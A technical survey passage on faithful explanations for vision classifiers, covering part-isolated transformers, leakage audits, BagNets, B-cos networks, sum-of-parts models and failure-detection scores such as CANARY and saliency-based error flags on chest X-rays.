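Since the mixing happens inside the backbone, the remedy is to mask the image before the final encoding. *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* proposed a network that selects regions and passes only those to a second ViT. Aniraj and colleagues later extended this to separate parts. In their first stage, a frozen backbone processes the whole image and a module like PDiscoFormer divides it into parts. In the second stage, another ViT receives a copy of the class token for each part, and each copy exchanges information only with the patches of its own part. The network predicts each attribute separately from every part and gives the most weight to the part with the highest score.

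Masks that are strictly 0 or 1 prevent leakage but give the first stage little guidance on where to extend a part, which soft masks provide at the risk of leaking. The method therefore computes the output with strict masks but calculates the gradients as if the masks were soft. On the X-rays, this combination raised the overlap from 0.58 for a single stage to 0.76, compared with 0.56 for strict masks alone and 0.28 for soft masks alone. Specificity on faces rose from 0.017 to 0.167.

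Some of the X-ray improvement probably comes from larger part masks. The combined method produced the largest masks, often covering both lungs when the other versions covered only the left one, and larger masks are more likely to touch the outlined region. Mask size doesn't explain the improvement in specificity.

Running two stages roughly doubles the computation per image, from 17 to 38 billion operations. On one graphics card, the speed fell from 310 to 143 images per second.

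### Encoding each explained region alone

A linear classifier can find leaked information in a part's features even if the network never uses it. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore tested whether part-based classifiers need the leaked information to recognise a class. In their isolation audit, each region that a network uses in its explanation passes through the ViT alone, with every other patch removed from the sequence. They first tested the trained networks unchanged, then retrained the last layers and the classifier on isolated regions. The accuracies on CUB were:

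| Network | Backbone | Whole image | Isolated | Isolated, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | CaiT-XXS | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | CaiT-XXS | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | ViT-B | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

The "isolated" column overstates the dependence on leakage. The networks were never trained on a wing without a bird around it, so some of the errors must come from the unfamiliar input. PDiscoFormer regained all but 3.7 points after retraining, so its parts contain nearly enough evidence to identify the species, although the original network wasn't identifying species from the parts alone. The prototype networks remained 29 to 67 points below their original accuracy. This is better evidence that they need information from outside their regions, though retraining only the last layers may not have let them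 adapt fully.

Region size also matters. ProtoViT matches at most four patches per prototype, and its 0.7% accuracy is close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave it their own, larger parts, its accuracy rose to 44.8%. They take this as proof that the collapse is not an artefact of the test, but it also suggests that much of the collapse came from how little of the image ProtoViT was given. The remaining gap of almost 38 points is still large.

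The audit provides less evidence about the original ProtoPNet, because the version in the table uses a ViT instead of a CNN. Its result shows what happens when the design is transferred to a transformer, but doesn't measure how much the 2018 network leaked.

### Evidence that stays when the part is gone

Two further measures work on pixels and don't require changes to the network. Let eₙ(x) be the evidence that a network credits to part n in image x. Let xₙ be the image with only that part left, and x₋ₙ the image with only that part removed. Then

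cross-part conflation = Σₙ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σₙ |eₙ(x)|

retained evidence = Σₙ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σₙ |eₙ(x)|

Suppose the wing's evidence is 2 and the head's is 1. If these become 1.4 and 0.9 when each part is shown alone, the conflation is (0.6 + 0.1)/3, or 23%. If painting over the wing leaves its evidence at 1.6, and painting over the head leaves its evidence at 0.8, the retained evidence is (1.6 + 0.8)/3, or 80%.

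On 200 CUB photographs, with the removed pixels replaced by the mean colour, Tomczyk and colleagues found:

| Network | Cross-part conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49% | 84% |
| ProtoPFormer | 34% | 84% |
| ProtoViT | 10% | 83% |
| PDiscoFormer | 43% | 66% |

They conclude that the rest of the image supplies most of the evidence credited to a part. But high retained evidence isn't enough to show this. If a part scored 0.8 on every possible image, retained evidence would be 100% and conflation would be zero, although nothing had leaked. Removing either the part or everything else hardly changed ProtoViT's scores, so a large constant component may explain much of its result. Conflation is the more reliable sign of leakage, because a constant component can't raise it.

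### A logit made of parts and pairs

IsoPartFormer, the network that Tomczyk and colleagues propose, has no conflation by design. It divides the bird into six parts, found without part labels, and encodes each one alone. It also encodes the 15 possible pairs of parts, since some evidence may lie in a combination, such as a dark head with a pale throat. The early layers process the two parts of a pair separately, and only the last few let them exchange information. The logit for class c is

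Σₖ s wₖ (cos(fₖ, P_{c,k}) − 1) + (s′/m) Σ_{pairs} (cos(f_{uv}, Q_{c,uv}) − 1)

where fₖ and f_{uv} are the features of a part and a pair, P and Q are learned prototypes for the class, wₖ is the share of the object that the part covers, m is the number of pairs present, and s and s′ are learned scales. The best possible value of each term is zero, when the features point in exactly the same direction as the prototype. The user therefore sees a comparison. If the wing contributes −0.2 to the predicted class and −1.4 on average to the next three, it adds 1.2 to the predicted class's lead over them.

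With a ViT-B backbone, IsoPartFormer reached 90.7% accuracy on CUB, compared with 92.2% for the same model with full attention. With the much larger ViT-g, the figures were 91.9% and 92.6%. The pairs of parts added 0.8 points overall and 2.9 points on the quarter of the test images that were hardest to classify from single parts.

Tomczyk and colleagues also removed each part from the photograph and compared the actual effect with the contribution the network had assigned to that part. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.34 for PDiscoFormer and 0.11 for ProtoViT. IsoPartFormer's high correlation follows largely from its design, because removing the wing can't change the term for the head. This property is still useful to someone who wants to know what would happen if the wing were hidden. Separate encoding doesn't guarantee a high correlation, though. SOP, which also encodes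 groups of patches separately and adds up their scores, had a rank correlation of only 0.04.

The cleanest evidence comes from changing one component of their own network at a time. With the same frozen backbone and parts, isolation raised the faithfulness score from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Fine-tuning with full attention instead gave the highest accuracy but lowered the faithfulness score to 0.31. Differences between backbones or training procedures can't explain the improvement from isolation, so it is good evidence that attention between parts makes the part scores less faithful.

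Another test replaced one part of a bird with the same part from another species. On the datasets of closely related classes, the term for that part then favoured the new part's class in 57% to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%. The terms for the other parts barely changed.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The study is a preprint in which the researchers audited competing networks and presented their own as the solution. The claim that IsoPartFormer is more accurate than leaky networks depends on its larger backbone. Averaged over 11 datasets, IsoPartFormer scored 94.3% with ViT-g but 93.0% with ViT-B, while the best leaky competitor, a 2025 prototype network by Zhu and colleagues, scored 93.7% with ViT-B. IsoPartFormer had a clearer advantage when all the networks had to work with isolated regions, and was the most accurate on ten of the 11 datasets.

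Some competitors became more accurate when retrained with isolated parts, which casts doubt on their whole-image results. PDiscoFormer's accuracy on aircraft rose from 50.6% with whole images to 84.7% with isolated parts, and SOP's accuracy on CUB rose from 80.5% to 87.9%. Removing information is unlikely to help that much. The original training settings probably didn't suit these networks or datasets, so the whole-image comparison may understate how accurate the competitors can be.

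IsoPartFormer's guarantee also applies only once the image has been divided into parts. The network finds the parts from features of the whole image, so the surroundings can influence which patches count as the wing. The weight wₖ also depends on the size of the other parts. The surroundings can likewise influence the masks from Aniraj and colleagues' first stage. This path is much narrower than full attention, but neither audit measured how much information passes through it.

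### When context is legitimate evidence

Someone defending ordinary ViTs could reply that using context isn't a fault. A birdwatcher who sees a wing in poor light also considers the bird's shape and the colour of its head. The results of Aniraj and colleagues confirm that context helps:

| Attribute prediction | Single stage | Isolated parts only | Both added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (mAP) | 34.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
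| Faces (mAP) | 72.0 | 63.5 | 73.9 |
| X-rays (area under the curve) | 87.6 | 81.0 | 88.4 |

They argue that adding the logits of the two stages avoids a choice between accuracy and interpretability. But the combined prediction includes the first stage, which leaks, so the guarantee covers only the second stage's share of the logit. If the first stage contributes 5 and the isolated parts contribute 1, a map of the isolated parts explains only one sixth of the combined logit.

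Whether context is acceptable depends on what the network is for. Doctors treat some collapsed lungs by inserting a chest drain, and a network can learn to recognise the condition by the drain. It would then do well on patients who are already being treated but might miss those who still need a diagnosis. If the features at the lung's position contain information about the drain, a map that highlights the lung won't show doctors that the network relied on the drain.

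The defence therefore justifies using context, but not crediting it to the wrong part. A faithful explanation of a context-dependent decision would have to show how much of the wing's score came from outside the wing, and from where. It would also have to predict how covering the wing or its surroundings would change the decision. IsoPartFormer's pair terms do some of this by crediting shared evidence to both parts, but they don't show how much each part contributed and can't represent evidence that depends on three parts at once. The network also doesn't use the background, which may have made it less accurate on ships and aircraft, where sea or sky is a useful clue.

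## Networks whose output is an exact sum over the image

IsoPartFormer's logit is a sum of terms for parts and pairs of parts. Other networks split the logit into contributions from small patches, single pixels or learned groups of patches. The contributions add up to the logit exactly, but covering part of the image won't necessarily lower the logit by that part's contribution.

### Adding up small patches

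The simplest design is the BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, made from a ResNet-50. They replaced many of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions. Each position in the last feature map then depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. If h(p) is the feature vector of patch p and there are P patches, then

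logit of class c = (1/P) Σₚ w_c · h(p)

In a BagNet, the evidence credited to a patch can only come from that patch. An ordinary CNN that ends in averaging and a linear layer has the same formula, but its features at one position can depend on much of the image.

With 33-pixel patches, the right class was among the network's top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, an early deep CNN. The heatmaps showed that the network recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers, because anglers hold the fish up for the photograph. They also made some errors easy to understand. For example, the network mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the image included green cucumber with apple-like edges.

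A BagNet's output doesn't depend on how distant patches relate to each other, so the effects of changing distant regions add up. Suppose a bird's head and tail are more than a patch width apart in the image. If painting over the head lowers the logit by 0.3 and painting over the tail lowers it by 0.2, painting over both lowers it by exactly 0.5. Brendel and Bethge found that the effects were also nearly additive in VGG-16 for regions more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions between regions.

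Even a BagNet's heatmap doesn't give the size of these effects, because a patch still gets a score after it is painted over. If a patch scored 6 and plain grey scores 1, painting the patch grey lowers the sum by 5 rather than 6. The Hindered Transformer, the modified ViT from *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, also combines patch-level information linearly, but loses some accuracy.

### Linear weights that depend on the image

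A linear classifier splits its score among single pixels, since each pixel contributes its value times its weight. One fixed set of weights is too simple for photographs, but a network can compute new weights for every image:

y = W(x)x

*Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) introduced CoDA networks, whose output is an exact sum over the image. Each unit computes Σⱼ wⱼ(x)xⱼ, with weights that depend on its input x, as the longer account in *Optimising for Interpretability* (2021) explains. Training a unit to produce large outputs for a set of inputs aligns its weights with those inputs. Stacking the units in layers preserves both the input-dependent weighted sum and the alignment.

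Ordinary networks with ReLU come close to this form. For a given image, each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so the whole network computes W(x)x + b(x), where W(x) is the gradient and b(x) is the combined effect of the biases, the constants that layers add. Without biases, the pixel contributions would add up exactly to the output, but the weights would still be hard to interpret because, as *B-cos GNNs* (2026) explains, they don't generally align with the input. The main benefit of CoDA networks and their successors is therefore that their weights align with the input, since a ReLU network without biases also gives an exact sum.

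### The B-cos unit

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, proposed a unit that can replace the linear units of existing architectures:

B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) ŵᵀx

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length one, cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights, and B is a number chosen before training, usually 2. With B = 1 the unit is linear. The output cannot exceed the length of x, and it reaches that limit only when the weights point in the same direction as x.

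Suppose a network unit has to distinguish a red-winged blackbird, with 4 units of red and 3 of black, from an all-black bird, with 0 of red and 6 of black. The table shows the network unit's output for each bird and the difference between the two outputs, for three choices of weights.

| Weights (red, black) | B = 1: red-winged, all-black | Gap | B = 2: red-winged, all-black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
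| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.4, −3.6 | 5.0 | 0.39, −2.16 | 2.55 |
| (1, 0) | 4.0, 0 | 4.0 | 3.2, 0 | 3.2 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 5.0, 3.6 | 1.4 | 5.0, 2.16 | 2.84 |

With B = 1, the first choice separates the birds best. Its weight for black is negative even though the red-winged blackbird is partly black, so its weights describe the difference between the two birds rather than the red-winged blackbird itself. With B = 2, the second choice is best, because the first choice's cosine with the red-winged blackbird is only 0.28, which reduces its output from 1.4 to 0.39. With B = 4, the third choice is best. It points in exactly the same direction as the red-winged blackbird, and its gap is 4.22, compared with 2.05 and 0.81 for the others.

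The real training loss encourages a large positive logit for the right class rather than maximising this gap, but a B-cos network can reach such a logit only if its weights align with the input. Raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, from 93.8% to 92.4%.

### From one unit to a map of pixels

For a given image, the cosine factor of each unit is just a number. Multiplying each unit's weights by its factor turns layer j into an ordinary matrix W̃ⱼ, and a series of matrices collapses into one:

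y = W̃_L … W̃₂W̃₁x = W(x)x

A pixel's contribution to class c is the sum, over its colour channels, of each channel's value times its weight in row c of W(x). For the single unit with weights (0.8, 0.6) and B = 2, the red-winged blackbird has a cosine of 1 with the weights, so red contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and black contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which add up to the output of 5.

A black pixel is three zeros in the usual encoding, so it could never contribute to the output. Böhle and colleagues therefore encode each pixel as six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and one minus each of them. This also lets them draw the weights in colour, and the drawings tend to resemble the object.

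Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, extended the method to ViTs. Once the attention weights for an image are computed, attention is a weighted sum of value vectors, so it fits into the same product of matrices. The resulting map traces each token's content back to the pixels. If a wing token contains information from the reeds, the map shows the reeds' contribution separately, which an attention map over the final tokens can't do.

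### Converting a pretrained network

Training from scratch is expensive, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, convert existing networks. They first rewrite a network for six-channel images by giving half of each first-layer weight to the original channel and minus half to its complement. After the usual normalisation, the complement is the negative of the original, so the output doesn't change. The result is already a B-cos network with B = 1, except for its biases. They then set B to 2, remove the biases and fine-tune. The accuracies on ImageNet were:

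| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

Conversion mostly gave better results than training from scratch and needed, on average, about a fifth of the training to reach the same accuracy. But the claim that conversion loses no accuracy does not hold for every starting network, since the better-trained ResNet-50 lost 3.6 percentage points.

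Results from 2026 show a larger gap on closely related classes. Tomczyk and colleagues measured 75.1% on CUB and 59.2% on aircraft for a B-cos ViT-B, compared with 90.7% and 90.3% for IsoPartFormer with a backbone of the same size. The B-cos network scored higher on dog breeds, at 89.2% compared with 87.7%. IsoPartFormer starts from DINOv2, so differences in pretraining probably explain part of these gaps.

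### What the localisation scores measure

The main test of B-cos maps is the grid pointing game. The tester joins photographs of nine different classes into a 3 by 3 grid and measures what fraction of the positive evidence for each class falls in that class's cell. Evidence spread evenly over the grid would score 11%. Böhle and colleagues reported nearly perfect scores for the maps from their CNNs, higher than those of any post-hoc method they tried on the same networks.

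Arya and colleagues obtained a localisation score of 47.2% for a converted ResNet-18 with biases and 87.6% without them, and accuracy was almost the same. The original network's weights scored 21.4%.

These scores are evidence that the maps are specific to a class, but they measure localisation rather than exactness. The output of a ReLU network without biases is an exact sum, yet its maps can still score badly. An accurate map would also lose points if the network used evidence from a neighbouring cell.

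Arya and colleagues explained the similarity between a text and the average of a converted CLIP model's final value vectors. The explanation map showed evidence spread widely over the image, but it became much sharper when they gave more weight to the vectors most similar to the text. This weighting changes the score being explained, so the sharper map exactly explains the new score, not CLIP's original one.

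### An exact sum is not a prediction

In the B-cos unit with weights (0.8, 0.6), black contributed 1.8 of the output of 5 and red contributed 3.2, but removing either one lowers the output by more than its contribution. Setting black to zero changes the input to (4, 0), which reduces its cosine with the weights from 1 to 0.8 and the output to 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56. The output therefore falls by 2.44 rather than 1.8. Removing red instead lowers it by 3.92 rather than 3.2. The two losses add up to 6.36, more than the whole output.

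With B = 1, both predictions would have been right. The cosine factor makes the weights easier to interpret, but it also makes them depend on the image, so W(x) describes only the image for which the network computed it. In a ViT, covering a patch of reeds could change the logit even if the patch's contribution was zero, because the reeds can affect how much attention the class token gives to the wing.

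Choosing better pixel contributions cannot fully solve this. Suppose a class scores 1 if a bird has both a red patch and a black wing, and 0 otherwise. Contributions of 0.5 each add up correctly for the whole bird, but wrongly predict a score of 0.5 when only one feature is present. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) defines the insertion error as the difference between the true effect of adding some features and the sum of their contributions. For one family of functions with such interactions, the paper proves a lower bound on the total error of any sum over single features, and the computed bound grew rapidly with the number of features. In the bird example, a single contribution for the red patch and black wing together has no error.

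### Adding up learned groups

Their network, SOP, therefore scores groups of patches. An attention module reads features of the whole image and forms up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the patches. A frozen backbone h then classifies the image once per group, with everything outside the group masked. A second attention module gives each group a weight, often zero:

logit = Σᵢ cᵢ h(gᵢ ⊙ x)

where gᵢ is the mask of group i and cᵢ its weight. Training uses only class labels, and any pretrained classifier can serve as the backbone. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, SOP's error rate was 26.7%, compared with 50.1% for a BagNet and 9.7% for the unmodified backbone. Running the backbone 20 times is slow, but five groups worked nearly as well.

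Because SOP chooses its masks from the whole image, their shapes could reveal the class. You et al. tested this by training a CNN to predict the class from the masks alone. Its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for masks from one of the post-hoc methods. SOP also had the best insertion and deletion scores of all the methods they compared.

Yet in the removal test by Tomczyk and colleagues, SOP's contributions barely predicted the actual effects of removal. SOP choosing new groups and weights for the altered image is a likelier reason than leakage, because only 1.7% of a group's evidence changed when the rest of the image was missing. Suppose two groups score 5 and 4 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for a logit of 4.6. The first contributes 3, but if the second receives all the weight once the first is gone, the logit falls by only 0.6. Groups can also overlap, so covering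 one may damage another. Reporting the effect of covering each group alongside its contribution would make users aware of both problems.

### Adding concepts to the sum

A pixel sum, like any other heatmap, does not identify concepts. *COMIX* (2025) adds them by combining B-cos features with prototypes. In principle, this lets users trace a prototype match back to the pixels that produced it.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, insert a sparse autoencoder without biases into a B-cos network. The later layers receive only the activation that the autoencoder rebuilds from its concepts, so the concepts are a step in the computation. If u_{p,k} is the strength of concept k at position p, the logit of class c splits into

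logit of class c = Σₖ Σₚ W(u)_{c,p,k} u_{p,k}

and each concept's strength splits in turn into contributions from pixels. In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit. Unlike the contributions from the discovery methods that Kumar and Ahuja tested, FaCT's add up to the network's output by design. The accuracy on ImageNet was less than three percentage points below that of the original B-cos networks.

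FaCT uses the same concepts for all classes, which helps explain why the network confuses one class with another. When it labelled a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the logits for both classes. The pixel map alone had not made the reason for the confusion clear.

When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their contributions, the logit fell faster than when they ordered them by Sobol indices or gradients. This supports the ranking, but the effect of deleting a concept can still differ in size from its contribution, because W(u) changes when the concept is removed. In one middle layer, accuracy dropped suddenly after the deletion of a few concepts that contribute to every decision. These concepts may therefore do little to explain why the network chose a particular class. The contributions still gave the best ranking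 when the researchers protected this set from deletion.

The exact sum doesn't help name the autoencoder's concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried CLIP-Dissect and picked the best of its top three suggestions for each concept. It produced "balls" and "jerseys" for two of the concepts in the basketball photograph, but "flexible" for the one they describe as limbs.

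## Confidence, features and attention as signals of a wrong decision

Even when a logit is an exact sum over the image, it can be highest for the wrong species, so users also need a warning when a label is probably wrong. Failure detection gives each prediction a reliability score, without knowing the true label, so that wrong predictions score lower than right ones. The score can come from the network's output, its features, its concept scores or an explanation. The usual choice is the largest softmax probability, which every classifier already computes, so another signal is useful only if it improves on that.

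### Measuring how well a score ranks predictions

Suppose a classifier labels six photographs of birds, listed here from most to least confident:

| Photograph | Confidence | Label | Error rate if the user accepts this row and those above | Lowest possible error rate for that many photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | right | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | right | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | wrong | 1/3 | 0 |
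| D | 0.80 | right | 1/4 | 0 |
| E | 0.60 | right | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| F | 0.55 | wrong | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for failure detection is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Four correct and two wrong predictions make eight pairs. A and B score higher than both errors, while D and E score higher than only F, so six of the eight pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.75. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5.

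In selective classification, the system accepts predictions above some threshold and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share it accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The area under it (AURC) is the average of the fourth column, 0.186. Even a perfect ranking would have an area of 0.089, the average of the last column, because two of the labels are wrong. The difference, 0.097, is the excess AURC, which makes it easier to compare networks with different accuracies.

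Two rankings can have the same AUROC but different excess AURCs. If C had the highest confidence, the AUROC would fall to 0.5 and the excess AURC would rise to 0.35. If F moved up to just below C instead, the AUROC would also be 0.5, but the excess AURC would be 0.17. The excess AURC gives more weight to errors at the top of the list, which a system would accept without human review.

### Calibration and unfamiliar images

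A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if about 80% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The six confidences average 0.80, but only 67% of the labels are right, so the classifier is overconfident. Squaring every confidence would lower the average to 0.66 and nearly remove the mismatch. It would not change their order, so the AUROC would stay the same. Giving all six photographs a confidence of 0.67 would match the overall accuracy, but the confidences would no longer indicate which labels to check.

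Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all logits by one number before the softmax. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, applied it to two networks that classify brain tumours. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 7 percentage points to 2 without changing any predicted labels. Temperature scaling isn't meant to change how images rank by confidence, though it can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes.

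Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting wrong decisions. A bird classifier should reject a photograph of a car because none of its labels is right. But many errors happen on ordinary photographs, such as one of a Brewer's blackbird that looks like a rusty blackbird. A network may also correctly label an unusual image, such as a drawing of a well-known species.

Methods designed to detect unfamiliar images can therefore fail badly at detecting errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared many of them on altered or unusual ImageNet photographs. With a ViT, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.854. The distance from an image's features to their nearest neighbours among all the training images had an AUROC of 0.494, no better than guessing.

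### Softmax confidence and two earlier trust scores

On three of the five main networks that Shin and Kim tested, no other single score did better on average than softmax confidence. On a fourth, ResNet-50, a score called Doctor, which also uses only the logits, was slightly better for most groups of images. Softmax confidence can't flag a confident error like C. Shin and Kim also point out that it reduces all the features to one number. A small change in the features noticeably affects that number only if it has a component along a single direction, so in a ViT with 768 features, small changes along the 767 perpendicular directions leave the confidence almost unchanged.

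This doesn't show that those directions contain information about errors. Any single-number score has the same property, including the one Shin and Kim propose. They accept that the argument only identifies where additional information could be, and that experiments are needed to test whether it is there.

TrustScore (2018), an early feature-based score, checks whether the classifier's label agrees with the nearest training examples of each class. In Shin and Kim's tests it was among the best feature-based scores, and on a Swin transformer, a variant of the ViT, it had a lower (better) excess AURC than softmax confidence. On the three networks where softmax confidence was the best single score, TrustScore's average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than that of softmax confidence. In one setting it was 0.13 lower.

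Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, proposed NetTrustScore, which rates a whole network. In its standard form, a right answer with confidence C earns C points and a wrong one earns 1 − C. The score averages these points within each class and then over the classes. Calculating it requires the true labels, so it can't be used to detect a wrong decision about a new, unlabelled photograph.

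The score is also a doubtful measure of trust. The network would score 0.65 on the six bird photographs if they were treated as one class. With a confidence of 1 for every photograph, it would have scored 0.67, although its confidence would then be no help in identifying the wrong labels. Of the four networks that Wong and colleagues tested, ResNet-50 had the highest score, 0.776. It was the most accurate, but it also had the highest average confidence on its wrong answers.

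### CANARY: distance to the predicted class

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, adds a feature distance to softmax confidence without retraining the network. The distance measures how typical the image is of the predicted class, excluding the directions in which the features vary most.

To prepare, CANARY collects the feature vectors φ(x) of all the training images that the network classifies correctly. It finds their mean μ and their main directions of variation V by principal component analysis, normally 512 of them. What remains of an image's features is the residual

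r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(φ(x) − μ)

For a ViT with 768 features, the residual has 256 dimensions. CANARY then measures the distance d(x) from this residual to the hundredth-nearest training residual of the predicted class. If the network labels a photograph "Brewer's blackbird", CANARY compares its residual only with those of correctly classified Brewer's blackbirds in the training set.

Distances and probabilities are on different scales, so CANARY converts both to percentiles with the help of correctly classified validation images. The typicality score s_r is the share of those images with a larger distance than x. The confidence score s_m is calculated in a similar way, so a low value means that few correctly classified images had such low confidence. The final score is

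S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

where the weight w comes from ordinary validation images. It ranged from 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, a CNN with relatively poor confidence scores, to 0.95 for the main ViT.

Suppose photograph C, the confident error, has s_m = 0.5 but an unusual residual, with s_r = 0.01. Photograph D has s_m = 0.3 and s_r = 0.6. With w = 0.8, C scores −1.48 and D scores −1.07, so D moves above C. If nothing else in the list changed, the AUROC would rise from 0.75 to 0.875. With w = 0.95, C scores −0.89 and D scores −1.17, so C stays above D.

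Shin and Kim tested each of five networks on 77 sets of altered or unusual images. Of these, 75 covered 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The other two were a collection of difficult natural photographs and one of drawings, sculptures and other depictions. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and image set by excess AURC, and in 379 by AUROC. The largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002.

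The improvements were small on average:

| Network | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

For the ViT, this amounts to about 8 more correctly ordered pairs in every 10,000. The gain was larger where softmax confidence was weaker. On drawings and other depictions, for example, the AUROC of the Swin transformer rose from 0.820 to 0.839. Shin and Kim also compared two ViTs of the same size that differed in their fine-tuning. The one with poorer confidence scores gained 0.42 percentage points and the other 0.08, which suggests that the gain depends more on the quality of the confidence scores than on the architecture.

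The count of 382 overstates the strength of the results. A score that gives confidence a weight of 0.95 will rarely do much better or worse than confidence alone. Also, 375 of the settings are corrupted versions of the same ImageNet photographs, so they aren't independent tests. The results are good evidence that CANARY is safe to add, but weaker evidence that a user would notice an improvement. CANARY also can't detect an error if the image looks typical of the wrong class in every respect, as Shin and Kim acknowledge.

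### Why most feature distances add little

A second score helps only if it corrects mistakes in the first one's ranking. Suppose a feature distance put the six photographs in the same order as their confidence. It would have an AUROC of 0.75 by itself, but adding it to the confidence would not change the ranking. A score with a lower AUROC could be more useful if it ranked C low.

Most feature distances carry largely the same information as the confidence. Training pushes the classes apart along certain directions in feature space, and the last layer uses those directions to compute the logits. An image that lies between two classes will therefore be far from both and also have low confidence. Shin and Kim measured this overlap. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all classes raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, but by only about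 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax confidence.

Comparing with the predicted class still mattered for difficult natural photographs, where it improved the combined score on every network. Comparing with all classes helped less and made the ViT's score slightly worse. This could also explain the uneven results of SIRC, an earlier method that combines confidence with a measure that ignores the predicted class. One version of SIRC was the best of all the methods in 35 settings, but in another setting its AUROC was 0.039 below that of confidence alone.

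Removing the main directions is harder to justify, because it barely affects CANARY's performance. When Shin and Kim varied the number of directions removed, starting from none, AUROC changed by at most 0.0021, and by less than 0.001 on the Swin transformer, which gained a lot from CANARY. They argue that a distance avoids the overlap only if it excludes these directions, and they explain the small changes by saying that the redundant part doesn't affect the combination anyway. That may be right, but it means that a plain distance to the predicted class would have worked about as well, so the removal mainly saves storage.

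### Heatmaps and wrong findings on chest X-rays

A doctor might expect a heatmap to expose an error by highlighting something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this with a CNN (DenseNet-121) and a ViT. They trained both models on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested them on X-rays from other patients at the same hospital, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi.

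Each model checked every X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as fluid or a collapsed lung, and made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions in total. Between 47% and 66% of the "yes" decisions were wrong, depending on the model and the site.

Chapagai and colleagues summarised each heatmap by its anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the heatmap's total inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

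If 90% of the heat lies in a chest region that fills 60% of the image, E is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A uniform heatmap has an E of 1. E was compared with the decision margin, which is the log-odds of the predicted probability minus the log-odds of the threshold for a positive call. A larger margin means more confidence. With a probability of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3, the margin is 0.41 − (−0.85), or about 1.25.

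The table shows the AUROC for separating right from wrong positive calls with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The last two columns show the results of adding enrichment as an input to a confidence-based detector. That detector combined the margin with the agreement between predictions for the X-ray and its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted it only on NIH patients.

| Site | CNN, enrichment | CNN, margin | ViT, enrichment | Change from adding enrichment, CNN | Change, ViT |
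|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 | +0.002 | 0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 | −0.009 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 | −0.023 | +0.002 |

At NIH, the ViT's margin had an AUROC of 0.660. Enrichment was close to chance in most cases and never beat the margin. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment to the transferred detector, for either model at any site.

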